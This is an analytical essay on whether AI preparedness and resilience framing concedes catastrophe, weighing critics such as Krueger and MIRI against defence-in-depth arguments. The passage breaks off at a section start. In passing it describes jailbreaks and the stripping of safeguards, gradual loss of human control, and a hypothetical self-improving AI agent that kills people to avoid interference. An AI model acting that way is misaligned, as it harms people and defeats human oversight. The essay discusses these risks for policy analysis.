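# Does AI preparedness talk concede that catastrophe is inevitable?

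## What AI preparedness means and how it differs from prevention

AI preparedness covers the ways a society gets ready for harm from artificial intelligence (AI). It includes adaptation, resilience and emergency preparedness. Adaptation means changing other parts of society to reduce harm from AI capabilities, without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Resilience is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Emergency preparedness consists of the plans, powers and drills for detecting and responding to an AI crisis. Prevention, also called prevention at the source, comes earlier and means stopping or limiting the development or release of dangerous AI systems so that the hazard does not arise. For example, a government practises prevention when it forbids a company to release a model that can design new pathogens, and preparedness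 when it stockpiles vaccines in case somebody uses such a model.

Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that British searches for "AI resilience" had risen 4,500 per cent in a year, though that figure depends heavily on how rare the phrase was before. More than 50 experts gave Woollaston their views on the term and could not entirely agree on its meaning. As such language has spread, a dispute has arisen over whether people who use it concede that an AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, is inevitable. Much of that dispute depends on where prevention stops and preparedness starts.

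### The chain from development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preparedness from prevention by breaking harm from AI into a chain of five steps. In development, someone builds an AI system or capability. In diffusion, it becomes available to users. In use, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. The initial harm is the first harmful event that results. The impact is the further damage that follows, to lives, money or national security.

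Their running example is spear phishing, a fraud in which an attacker sends a particular person a message tailored to win that person's trust, in order to get into a computer system. A company develops a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal messages, then releases it to the public. A criminal uses the model to send such messages automatically to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One message works, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files, which is the initial harm. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

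Policymakers can intervene before each of the five steps. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act before development or diffusion "capability-modifying", because they change what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them. Measures that act before the other three steps are adaptation. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence lowers the chance that it succeeds if it happens, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

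| Step | Intervention before it | Against the phishing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | The AI company declines to build a model with the dangerous capability, or trains the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably |
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | The AI company releases the model in stages, keeps it on its own servers, and cuts off customers who break its terms |
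| Use | Adaptation: avoidance | Firms make the names and contact details of their staff harder to find |
| Initial harm | Adaptation: defence | The manufacturer trains staff to spot phishing, installs warning tools, and lets very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | Adaptation: remedy | The manufacturer plants false documents among the real ones; the government gives staff with relevant know-how less reason to work for the foreign state |

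Bernardi and colleagues offer the development and diffusion measures for AI systems in general, and the other measures for the phishing case. The last measure in the table is based on the observation that stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them. Punishing the criminal would count as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of punishment deters crime.

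Capability modification covers more than prevention at the source. A company that adds a filter to a chatbot and releases it anyway has modified its capabilities, but has not stopped or limited the release. Somebody who wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems may therefore see little difference between a filter and a course that teaches people to spot phishing, because both leave the system in use. Adaptation can also restrict how AI is used. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, count as avoidance a rule that keeps AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy.

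Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while "holding fixed" which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. The phrase "holding fixed" invites the charge of surrender, but it is harmless as a method. An engineer estimating the value of a flood wall has to suppose a flood, without taking a view on whether anyone could have prevented it. Bernardi and colleagues make a similar comparison to climate policy, where mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that still happens. They present adaptation as a complement to work on the systems themselves, and they also recommend influencing how AI spreads, by having companies release new systems in stages to give society time to adjust. But they forecast that control over capabilities will become less feasible as training costs fall. A hurried reader can easily confuse this forecast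 with the assumption in the definition and conclude that the spread of dangerous AI is inevitable.

How much the later steps can do depends on the harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the paper's authors, considers phishing for financial scams, with spam filters as the defence and insurance or compensation as the remedy. Money is easy to give back, but weapon designs are hard to take back, and planting false documents is a much weaker remedy than a refund. Bernardi and colleagues also apply the chain to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more high-stakes decisions to AI systems until people can no longer oversee them. Their remedy is for government agencies to strip harmful AI decision-makers of their roles, somewhat as competition authorities act against companies. This requires agencies with the power to do it.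 If regaining control is very hard or impossible, there may be nobody left to apply the remedy, and the protection has to come from the earlier steps. Preparing for a bad incident is therefore quite different from preparing for the worst catastrophe, though both are called preparedness.

### Resilience, emergency preparedness and the people who use the words

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt by continually identifying risks from AI, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Other writers use the word more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper and Mindermann (2026) and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the task as to "identify, resist, absorb, recover, and adapt to emerging AI risks". For example, if criminals use AI to try to break into a hospital's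 network, the hospital can resist by requiring a second proof of identity at every login. It can absorb an attack by cutting off infected machines while backup systems keep the wards running, recover by restoring records from offline copies, and adapt by changing whatever let the attackers in.

Emergency preparedness is the part of AI preparedness that deals with the crisis itself. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, treat it separately in a scheme for measuring how ready a country is for AI-related harm. They distinguish vulnerability (background conditions such as poor public health), coping capacity (what a country can do immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that make the shock less likely or less severe). For a chemical or biological attack, coping capacity would include emergency response plans and stocks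 of medicines, while adaptive capacity would include screening orders for synthetic genetic material. When they tried the scheme on Australia, they found room for improvement in areas including medical stockpiles. They could not tell whether the country's resilience was adequate, because nobody has defined an adequate level. The lack of an agreed standard matters if preparedness competes with prevention for money.

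The British government has been especially explicit about preparedness. On 12 October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that officials were drawing up plans for "how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm". AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Narayan said that in such an incident officials need to find the cause fast, stop the harm from spreading and help the people it has hurt, which is a fair working description of emergency preparedness. The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), included a warning that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies for which governments have planned.

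Researchers have moved in the same direction. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus divided research into three areas: assessing risks, building safe systems, and controlling systems after deployment. In 2026 Casper and Mindermann added a fourth, societal resilience, arguing that a growing number of incidents showed prevention alone was not enough. Their model is defence in depth, in which several independent layers of protection keep the failure of one from leading to disaster. Policy institutes also use the word "resilience" for narrower problems. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky propose a "resilience agenda" for American critical infrastructure, where they see operators adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

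The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit arm of the company behind ChatGPT, also has a resilience programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba set out in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Zaremba defines AI resilience as the "ecosystem approach" that society needs to reduce the risks of AI and get the most from its benefits. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to resilience and curing diseases together, over an unspecified number of years, though press accounts often attribute the whole sum to resilience. The programme's four initial areas are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effect of AI on young people, and "AI model safety", which covers the behaviour of the models themselves. Much of that last area is capability modification in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, so a programme's label is a poor guide to which steps of the chain it funds.

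### What it would mean to concede inevitability

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and it can change how people judge the issue. In the simplest case, the facts are identical and only the wording changes, as when a surgeon tells a patient either that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation or that 10 die. Political framing is usually looser, because speakers draw attention to different parts of an issue. One minister may present an AI bill as a way to keep hospitals running, while another presents the same bill as a way to keep companies from building dangerous systems. The worry about preparedness talk is that its framing, by dwelling on recovery, leaves listeners with the impression that disaster is inevitable, even if speakers never say so.

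Dangerous AI, or the catastrophe it causes, is inevitable, strictly speaking, if it will come whatever anyone decides. Three different things could count as conceding that it is inevitable.

The words used in preparedness talk might themselves concede that catastrophe is inevitable. After interviewing Zaremba, Heath (2026) argued in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that the word "resilience" implied that OpenAI was comfortable presenting the advance of AI as inevitable, "something to be withstood". Zaremba had given Heath some grounds for this by saying, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." (To align an AI system is to make it pursue what its makers intend.) Yet in the foundation's essay Zaremba calls alignment "critical" and adds that a good outcome is not guaranteed. Heath's complaint also concerns the advance of the technology, while others discuss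 the harm it may cause. Casper and Mindermann write that people should expect frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to cause "some incidents and systemic harm" even with safeguards in place. According to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Narayan called a major cyber attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable". None of them has claimed that catastrophe is certain.

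Readers might conclude that catastrophe is inevitable even if a preparedness plan doesn't say so. A carefully hedged plan can still leave a reader feeling that nobody can prevent it, and a gloomy one can make a reader demand a ban. Psychologists and economists have reasons to expect that preparedness talk could either weaken or strengthen support for prevention. Under moral hazard, people take more risk because they are protected from its consequences, so news of good defences could reduce support for prevention. Under risk salience, hearing about protective measures makes a danger feel real and raises support for preventing it. Finding out which effect is stronger requires experiments in which researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare what each group believes and which policies it supports.

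Or the concession might show in how institutions use their money and authority, which can differ from what they say in either direction. On 12 October, Narayan gave AI companies a purely preventive message, that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Yet Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told IT Pro that the accompanying package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Polo is a critic, and the government has said that it will legislate where necessary, but the firm commitments made that day were mainly to testing, cyber defence and incident planning. The OpenAI Foundation does the opposite, funding model safety under the heading of resilience. The relevant evidence is the text of laws, the size of budgets and the powers that officials hold. Even full accounts would not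 settle the question, because money spent on emergency planning weakens prevention only if it would otherwise have gone to prevention.

A finding about how a preparedness document is worded, how it affects voters, or how much government staff time it uses does not answer the other two questions. A fatalistic document might frighten voters into backing strict limits on AI, and a carefully worded one might still take up the only staff a ministry has.

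There are three broad positions in the dispute. Critics hold that preparedness talk treats catastrophe as inevitable and so weakens the effort to stop dangerous AI from being built. Defenders hold that preparedness works alongside prevention, supports the case for it, and is easier to pass into law. A third group favors resilience instead of restrictions, holding that society should let AI development continue and focus on withstanding the results. People in this group can treat the advance of AI as inevitable while denying that catastrophe is.

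## The case that preparedness talk treats catastrophe as inevitable

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher and professor in Montreal, runs Evitable, a non-profit that wants to end the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task. Evitable says its core message is that AI is "not inevitable, it is a political choice". In January 2026 a survey asked Krueger and more than 200 other people how individuals and societies could become resilient to the changes AI brings. Krueger (2026) replied that the questions seemed "premised on the continued existence of humans". He wrote that the main thing to do right now was to ban the development of more powerful AI by international agreement.

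Few of his allies criticize resilience so directly. Most dispute the belief that nobody can stop the technology. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that it was not too late to step back from superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, disputed a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "Technology happens because it is possible". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns against treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, as AI's inevitable future. A government could accept all three arguments and still prepare for disasters, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

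Other writers do criticise protective measures, usually because they expect the measures to fail. They include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, and a former British defence secretary. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* goes further and treats protective work as part of the danger, but it criticises research on AI models, not emergency planning. The charge that preparedness talk concedes catastrophe therefore combines two complaints that people mostly make separately, one about fatalism and one about weak defences.

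### What the wording takes for granted

A question can assume something without stating it. Any direct answer to "When did you stop smoking?" concedes that the person used to smoke. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and "when, not if" can work the same way. Officials who ask how the country will cope when AI causes a disaster assume that a disaster will come without arguing for it, so nobody disputes the assumption and the discussion moves on to stockpiles and phone trees.

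James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the term "alignment" presupposes both that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe describes circles in which people debate when AGI will come and how disruptive it will be, but take its arrival for granted.

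*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) explains how assuming that superintelligence is inevitable could affect policy. If AI outperforms people at every job, the usual proposal is for governments to tax the AI economy and pay everybody an income. Borretti asks why a state that no longer needs its citizens' work would go on paying them. He says AI safety researchers who take superintelligence as given reply that society will need laws and institutions to keep the state in check. He calls this "shuffling the papers", because he thinks no law can protect people who have lost all economic weight. In his view, the remedy is never to build superintelligence, but people who assume it is inevitable will not notice that option. His example depends on a very pessimistic view of institutions. States already support many people who do no paid work, though they do so with taxes on people who do. But his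 general point, that a planner who has ruled out prevention will keep looking for ways to cope, however poor, does not depend on that pessimism.

It is harder to tell from the wording what anyone believes. The instruction "When the alarm sounds, leave by the nearest exit" doesn't imply that there will be a fire. One rough test is to replace "when" with "if" and see whether the plan changes. Narayan's plans for incidents involving AI agents would need the same steps either way. His remark that a major cyber attack was "likely, if not inevitable" is an explicit forecast, but a country can recover from a cyber attack.

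The survey Krueger answered also allowed for more resistance to AI than his reply suggests. Its organisers wrote that AI was "likely" to play a much larger part in people's lives, and asked how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with" the change. They also asked what actions people must take right now, and Krueger answered by proposing a ban. The philosopher Lavazza (2026), answering the same questions, wrote that resilience "cannot mean passive adaptation to technological inevitability" and recommended limits on full automation in certain areas of life.

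Krueger's complaint was also nearly the reverse of the usual criticism of preparedness, because he accused the organisers of assuming that people would be around to adapt, not of assuming a catastrophe. The questions were premised on the likely advance of AI, so his reply is good evidence that people discussing resilience can skip over whether to build more powerful systems, but poor evidence that they treat disaster as certain.

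*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the closest thing to scholarly support for this view. It compares three manifesto-style texts, by MIRI, the technology investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms, and then looks more briefly at government policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Britain's AI Security Institute, whose subjects include societal resilience, accepts "the inevitability of increasingly powerful models". But the institute has no power to forbid a model, so its approach may reflect its remit rather than a belief about the future. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they analysed documents and cannot tell how such ideas reach policymakers.

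They also call MIRI's own account "explicitly fatalistic", because it presents disempowerment or extinction as virtually certain unless governments act drastically. That stretches the word, since a forecast that depends on what governments do is a reason to act, not a claim of inevitability. By the same reasoning, an official who plans for a disaster in case prevention fails isn't treating it as inevitable either.

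### Nobody left to recover

Krueger wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years if nobody changes course, and he thinks human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. This might happen quickly, through a rogue system, or slowly, as people lose control of one institution after another.

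Des Browne, the former defence secretary, makes a similar argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, Browne says, leading AI scientists are now telling governments that nobody has a technical means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people. He calls the AI Security Institute important, but says it "cannot defend us" once anybody builds a superintelligent system, and that there will be no second chance to avoid extinction.

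Browne asserts that defence would fail, and the MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to explain why in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and biological weapons may be among them. Even defences that would eventually work may come too late. Engineers might one day secure every critical computer system, for instance, but AI that can attack those systems will probably arrive before AI has helped to secure them all. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has thought to guard against. Scher and colleagues call societal resilience a noble aim but judge it insufficient.

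Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, took the same position in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He wants companies to patch their software and wants gene-synthesis firms to screen orders for dangerous material, but says nobody can defend everything.

The argument is right that remedies cannot help after everyone has died. But Krueger's claim is conditional, so the value of preparedness depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and a vaccine stockpile would save five million lives on average in a world that survives. Its expected benefit is then two million lives, which is not meaningless. Now suppose a treaty cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that is worth 80 million expected lives, or 40 times as much. On these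 invented figures, prevention clearly comes first if the treaty can deliver that reduction, but the stockpile is still worth having. Governments have to choose between them only when both need the same money or the same officials.

The no-aftermath argument also covers fewer disasters than its tone suggests. Scher and colleagues list economic upheaval, wars, large cyber attacks, new biological weapons and AI-assisted repression as possible results of advanced AI, but write that "humanity can probably survive them". The extinction risk that worries them most comes from AI systems capable enough to disempower humanity for good. British officials are planning for cyber attacks and AI-agent incidents, which are among the survivable disasters, so the argument gives them no reason to stop. It is also weaker against a slow loss of control, which might give people years to notice what was happening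 and take decisions back from machines. It is strongest against anyone who offers resilience as the answer to a sudden takeover.

Emergency preparedness can also aim to prevent catastrophe, and the critics want some of it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and concludes that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, governments build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it for a long halt. Scher and colleagues add that leaders will need measures they can adopt quickly once they decide to act. Someone has to design the inspections, find the chips and draft the treaty text beforehand, and that work is emergency preparedness.

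Krueger's career also supports this view. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose work included advising officials on preparing for worst cases. He left in early 2024 and has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS". Mattila presents this as a complaint that the methods fall short of the problem, which is different from saying that officials should not have prepared.

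### Expecting the other side to race

People who believe a halt is impossible may make it so. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The feasibility of a Pause* that overconfidence in our own powerlessness can only act as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Bourgon made the same point at the end of his interview.

The belief matters because a pause depends on others pausing too. Scher and colleagues describe developers who race while fearing catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each would do better if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. They note that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he thinks the race would happen without him. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but could not bind anyone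 else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The mechanism can be modeled as a game in which two parties each choose to pause or race. Each number is one party's payoff from a combination of choices, and higher is better.

| | The other side pauses | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 2 |

Suppose one party thinks the other side will pause with probability *p*. Pausing then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has a payoff of 2 whatever the other side does, so the party should pause only if *p* is greater than one half. If *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the expected payoff of pausing falls from 2.4 to 1.8, and the party switches from pausing to racing. It does so even though its view of the danger hasn't changed and it would still prefer that both sides pause.

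The other side faces the same payoffs, so one party's doubts can increase the other's. If both race, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both paused, and neither can do better by pausing alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone. A fatalistic message can therefore break a pause without persuading anybody that pausing is a bad idea.

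The result depends on the numbers in the table. If the payoff for racing against a side that had paused were 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which more trust would not lead either side to pause. The self-fulfilling argument therefore holds only if both sides would rather see everyone stop than win the race.

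Borretti thinks the United States and China would feel this way once they understood the danger, because neither wants to destroy itself. Scher and colleagues report that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If so, both had to become more worried before their beliefs about each other could matter much.

A loss of confidence doesn't always change the choice. The party still pauses if *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and still races if it falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The belief also concerns what a rival will do, and a British plan for dealing with rogue AI agents gives Beijing little information about Washington. Beijing would learn much more if an American president said that nobody could stop AI. If preparedness talk doesn't change *p*, this form of the argument doesn't apply. Bourgon's evidence is that he meets many people who are worried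 but resigned, including in Facebook comments. That suggests fatalism is common among people who comment, but it doesn't show that emergency planning caused it.

Preparedness could still change the decision through the other numbers in the table. A party pauses when *p* exceeds (*R* − *L*)/(*B* − *L*), where *R* is the payoff for racing, *L* the payoff for pausing alone and *B* the payoff when both pause. Suppose good defences make racing look safer and raise its payoff from 2 to 3. The threshold rises to three quarters, and a party at 0.6 now races even though it trusts its rival as much as before, which is a form of moral hazard. But resilience might also protect a country that pauses alone against a rival's more powerful AI. If that raises the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to one third, and a party at 0.45 pauses. The game alone does not determine which effect is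 bigger.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND research institute project, Mazarr hopes for something like the second effect. He proposes mutual restraint together with resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war, so he at least sees no contradiction between preparing and holding back.

ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* recommends avoiding this problem with a global prohibition built on conditional agreements, so that no country pauses alone. In the game, a party that promises to pause only if the other does gets 4 when the other agrees and 2 when it refuses. Because it never gets 0, the promise is worth making even at a low *p*, as long as each side can check what the other is doing. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that consists mostly of such checks, including chip tracking and data centre inspections. Fatalism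 could still keep governments from opening talks, but a treaty with good verification relies much less on the trust that fatalism weakens.

### Who gains from a manageable danger

O'Sullivan's main argument is about power. He says company leaders who warn of an AI catastrophe while building the technology have made themselves "humanity’s reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous capital, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. He thinks these leaders manufacture inevitability, because their prediction attracts the resources that make it come true. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions.

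O'Sullivan writes about superintelligence, but his argument extends easily to emergency plans. If officials treat dangerous AI as a natural event that nobody controls, they will naturally turn to the companies that build it for predictions and protection. These companies know the systems best, can sell defensive tools, and can fund resilience programmes, as OpenAI's foundation does. Company safety frameworks fit this pattern too, because developers write their own conditions for going ahead. The public, meanwhile, pays for much of the clean-up. O'Sullivan similarly complains that in the investment boom, firms keep the gains if the promised breakthroughs come and the public bears the sunk costs if they do not.

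Bourgon doubts that the warnings are a sales technique. He can think of no other industry that tried to win investors by saying its product might kill everyone. He adds that many AI executives held these views before they ran their companies, and that the companies lobby hard against regulation, which warnings of extinction tend to invite. This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is fake, but a weaker one to O'Sullivan, whose point holds equally well if the executives are sincere and who would predict the lobbying Bourgon describes.

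A speaker's motive affects how far readers should trust them, but it can't show that they are wrong. An AI company's claim that nobody can stop AI deserves strong skepticism, but hospitals need back-up systems whoever recommends them. Many advocates of preparedness, including Narayan and his officials, also have no AI to sell. The argument about motives is more useful for asking who pays for each plan and who makes the decisions. A taxpayer-financed fund that companies advise suits developers much better than a levy on them to pay for the same stockpile, though both count as preparedness.

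O'Sullivan and Krueger also disagree about how much attention extinction deserves. O'Sullivan thinks that fear of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. AlgorithmWatch similarly objects to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers". Krueger thinks officials keep avoiding the subject of extinction. The two men overlap on policy, though. O'Sullivan suggests that governments could require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous areas of AI research.

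## The case that preparedness and prevention work together

Most people who argue for AI preparedness also want limits on AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, recommend that companies and governments test powerful systems before release, and they want more adaptation as well. Their main argument is that limits will sometimes fail, so a country needs other protection behind them. Some defenders go further and claim that preparing for a crisis can make prevention work better. If they are right, critics who oppose preparedness weaken the prevention they want.

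### Why limits on AI may not be enough

Bernardi and colleagues argue for supplementing limits on AI capabilities with adaptation because the limits get harder to apply over time, aren't failsafe, and block good uses along with bad ones.

Limits on AI get harder to apply as AI gets cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator who caps AI at a fixed level of capability therefore has to supervise more and more developers, perhaps one day including individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think this is impractical and undesirable.

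That argument applies best to capabilities that somebody already has. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules aimed at the most advanced systems at any given time may remain more feasible, and those are the systems that Krueger and MIRI want to halt. But even under a halt, existing capabilities could become cheaper to reproduce. Suppose the most capable system allowed costs $100 million to train on the day governments agree to go no further, and the price keeps falling tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim implied. Four years later, the same system costs $1 million. Unless governments also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, more and more people will be able to build systems at the permitted limit, and society would have to adapt to those systems even if the ban on superintelligence held.

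Safeguards fail in several ways. Some developers leave them out, as the French company Mistral did with some models so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Small teams with a copy of a model can cheaply strip its safeguards. Other users get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Models also leak. Meta's Llama, for example, appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. These failures show that safeguards aren't enough, but they don't settle whether to add adaptation, a ban or both. A supporter of a ban could cite every one of them, since a model that is never trained can't be leaked or jailbroken.

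The third reason is that limits on AI also block beneficial uses. A company that removes knowledge of viruses from its model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Restricting the open release of models has similar drawbacks, because openness helps outsiders check them and spreads power among more companies. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society that adapts well can have more of these benefits at an acceptable risk. How much these losses matter depends on the danger the limit is meant to prevent. Losing a virology lesson is serious if that danger is small, but very minor if it is extinction.

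Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that adaptation is enough on its own. Their examples of success are the declines in pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain, both of which took deliberate effort, such as speed limits and road safety campaigns. The decline in smoking also took decades, even after people widely understood its harms. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that this is worst where a short delay allows permanent damage. Smoking and road accidents caused harm gradually and left institutions intact to respond, so they are weak evidence about a sudden catastrophe that damages those institutions.

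### Several layers of protection

The usual argument for keeping both preparedness and prevention is defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science prepared with more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They treat resilience as a layer of protection across society, on top of the safeguards in AI models and companies' own risk management. Some of the measures they count as resilience, such as outside audits before a system's release, could also serve prevention. The survey makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't advise governments on how to divide their money between the two.

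Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber attacks are relatively mature, but software that detects AI-made images and text is still at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI in particular. Funding is also short. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, with a maximum of £200,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged much more, but its pledge also covers curing diseases. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to incentives, since everybody shares the benefits of resilience and no single organisation gains enough to pay for it. Preparedness may be easier to pass than restrictions, as its defenders say, but governments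 and companies have not yet funded it on a large scale.

Layers also help less when one event can break several of them. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. AI can cause the same problem less visibly. Bengio and colleagues note that a tool for finding software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so research meant to strengthen defences can also strengthen attacks.

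Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give the idea a mathematical form. A risk has to get past three layers before it kills everybody. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. (Their "resilience" is narrower than the usual one. Preparedness, as governments use the idea, covers both response and resilience.) They write the probability of extinction as

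*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and *e* is the chance that it kills everybody once it is global. Take an engineered pandemic with invented figures of 20 per cent, 50 per cent and 1 per cent. The probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three brings it down to one in two thousand. So cutting *c* by ten percentage points does exactly as much good as cutting *g* by 25 points or *e* by half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ignore the number of points and ask which factor they can halve most often for the money.

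The first halving of a neglected factor is usually cheap and later ones cost more, so a planner with a large budget ends up spending on all three layers. A small budget may run out before a second layer becomes the better buy, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only if total spending is relatively high. They also say that nobody should fund a nearly hopeless layer. They give the example of a large asteroid, which would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe once it hit the Earth, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food for survivors.

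This exception matters a great deal for AI, because an intelligent opponent can anticipate survival plans and work around them, which a virus cannot do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an AI agent that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Suppose such a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of starting and then a 95 per cent chance of getting past each of the two later layers, which makes the probability of extinction about 9 per cent. If preparedness lowers both later figures to 90 per cent, the probability falls to 8.1 per cent. Halving the chance that the takeover starts lowers it to 4.5 per cent instead. On these figures the formula supports Krueger and MIRI, who put prevention first for this kind of disaster, while for a pandemic it supports spending on every layer.

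Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model interactions between layers, and the dispute is about one such interaction. If good emergency plans made governments relax about development, *g* would fall but *c* would rise. In the pandemic example, plans that halved *g* would do no good if they also doubled *c* from 20 to 40 per cent. Moral hazard would have to be that strong to cancel the benefit. The formula can't predict how strong moral hazard is, though experiments on climate messages have tried to measure it.

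Preparedness can also help prevention, because disasters damage the institutions that prevent other disasters. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened when two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes crowded the taxiways, so pilots had to taxi along the runway that other planes were using for take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case to show how one event can disable the protection against the next. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence on extinction risks, similarly concludes that a civilisation that deals robustly with lesser catastrophes will be much better placed to meet an extinction-level threat. A government still struggling with a huge cyber attack has less attention for an AI treaty, so a country that recovers quickly is better able to prevent further disasters.

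### How preparing for a crisis can help to prevent one

The stronger claim, that preparedness makes prevention work better, depends on the measure. A vaccine stockpile does nothing to stop a company from training a dangerous model, but other preparedness measures might help.

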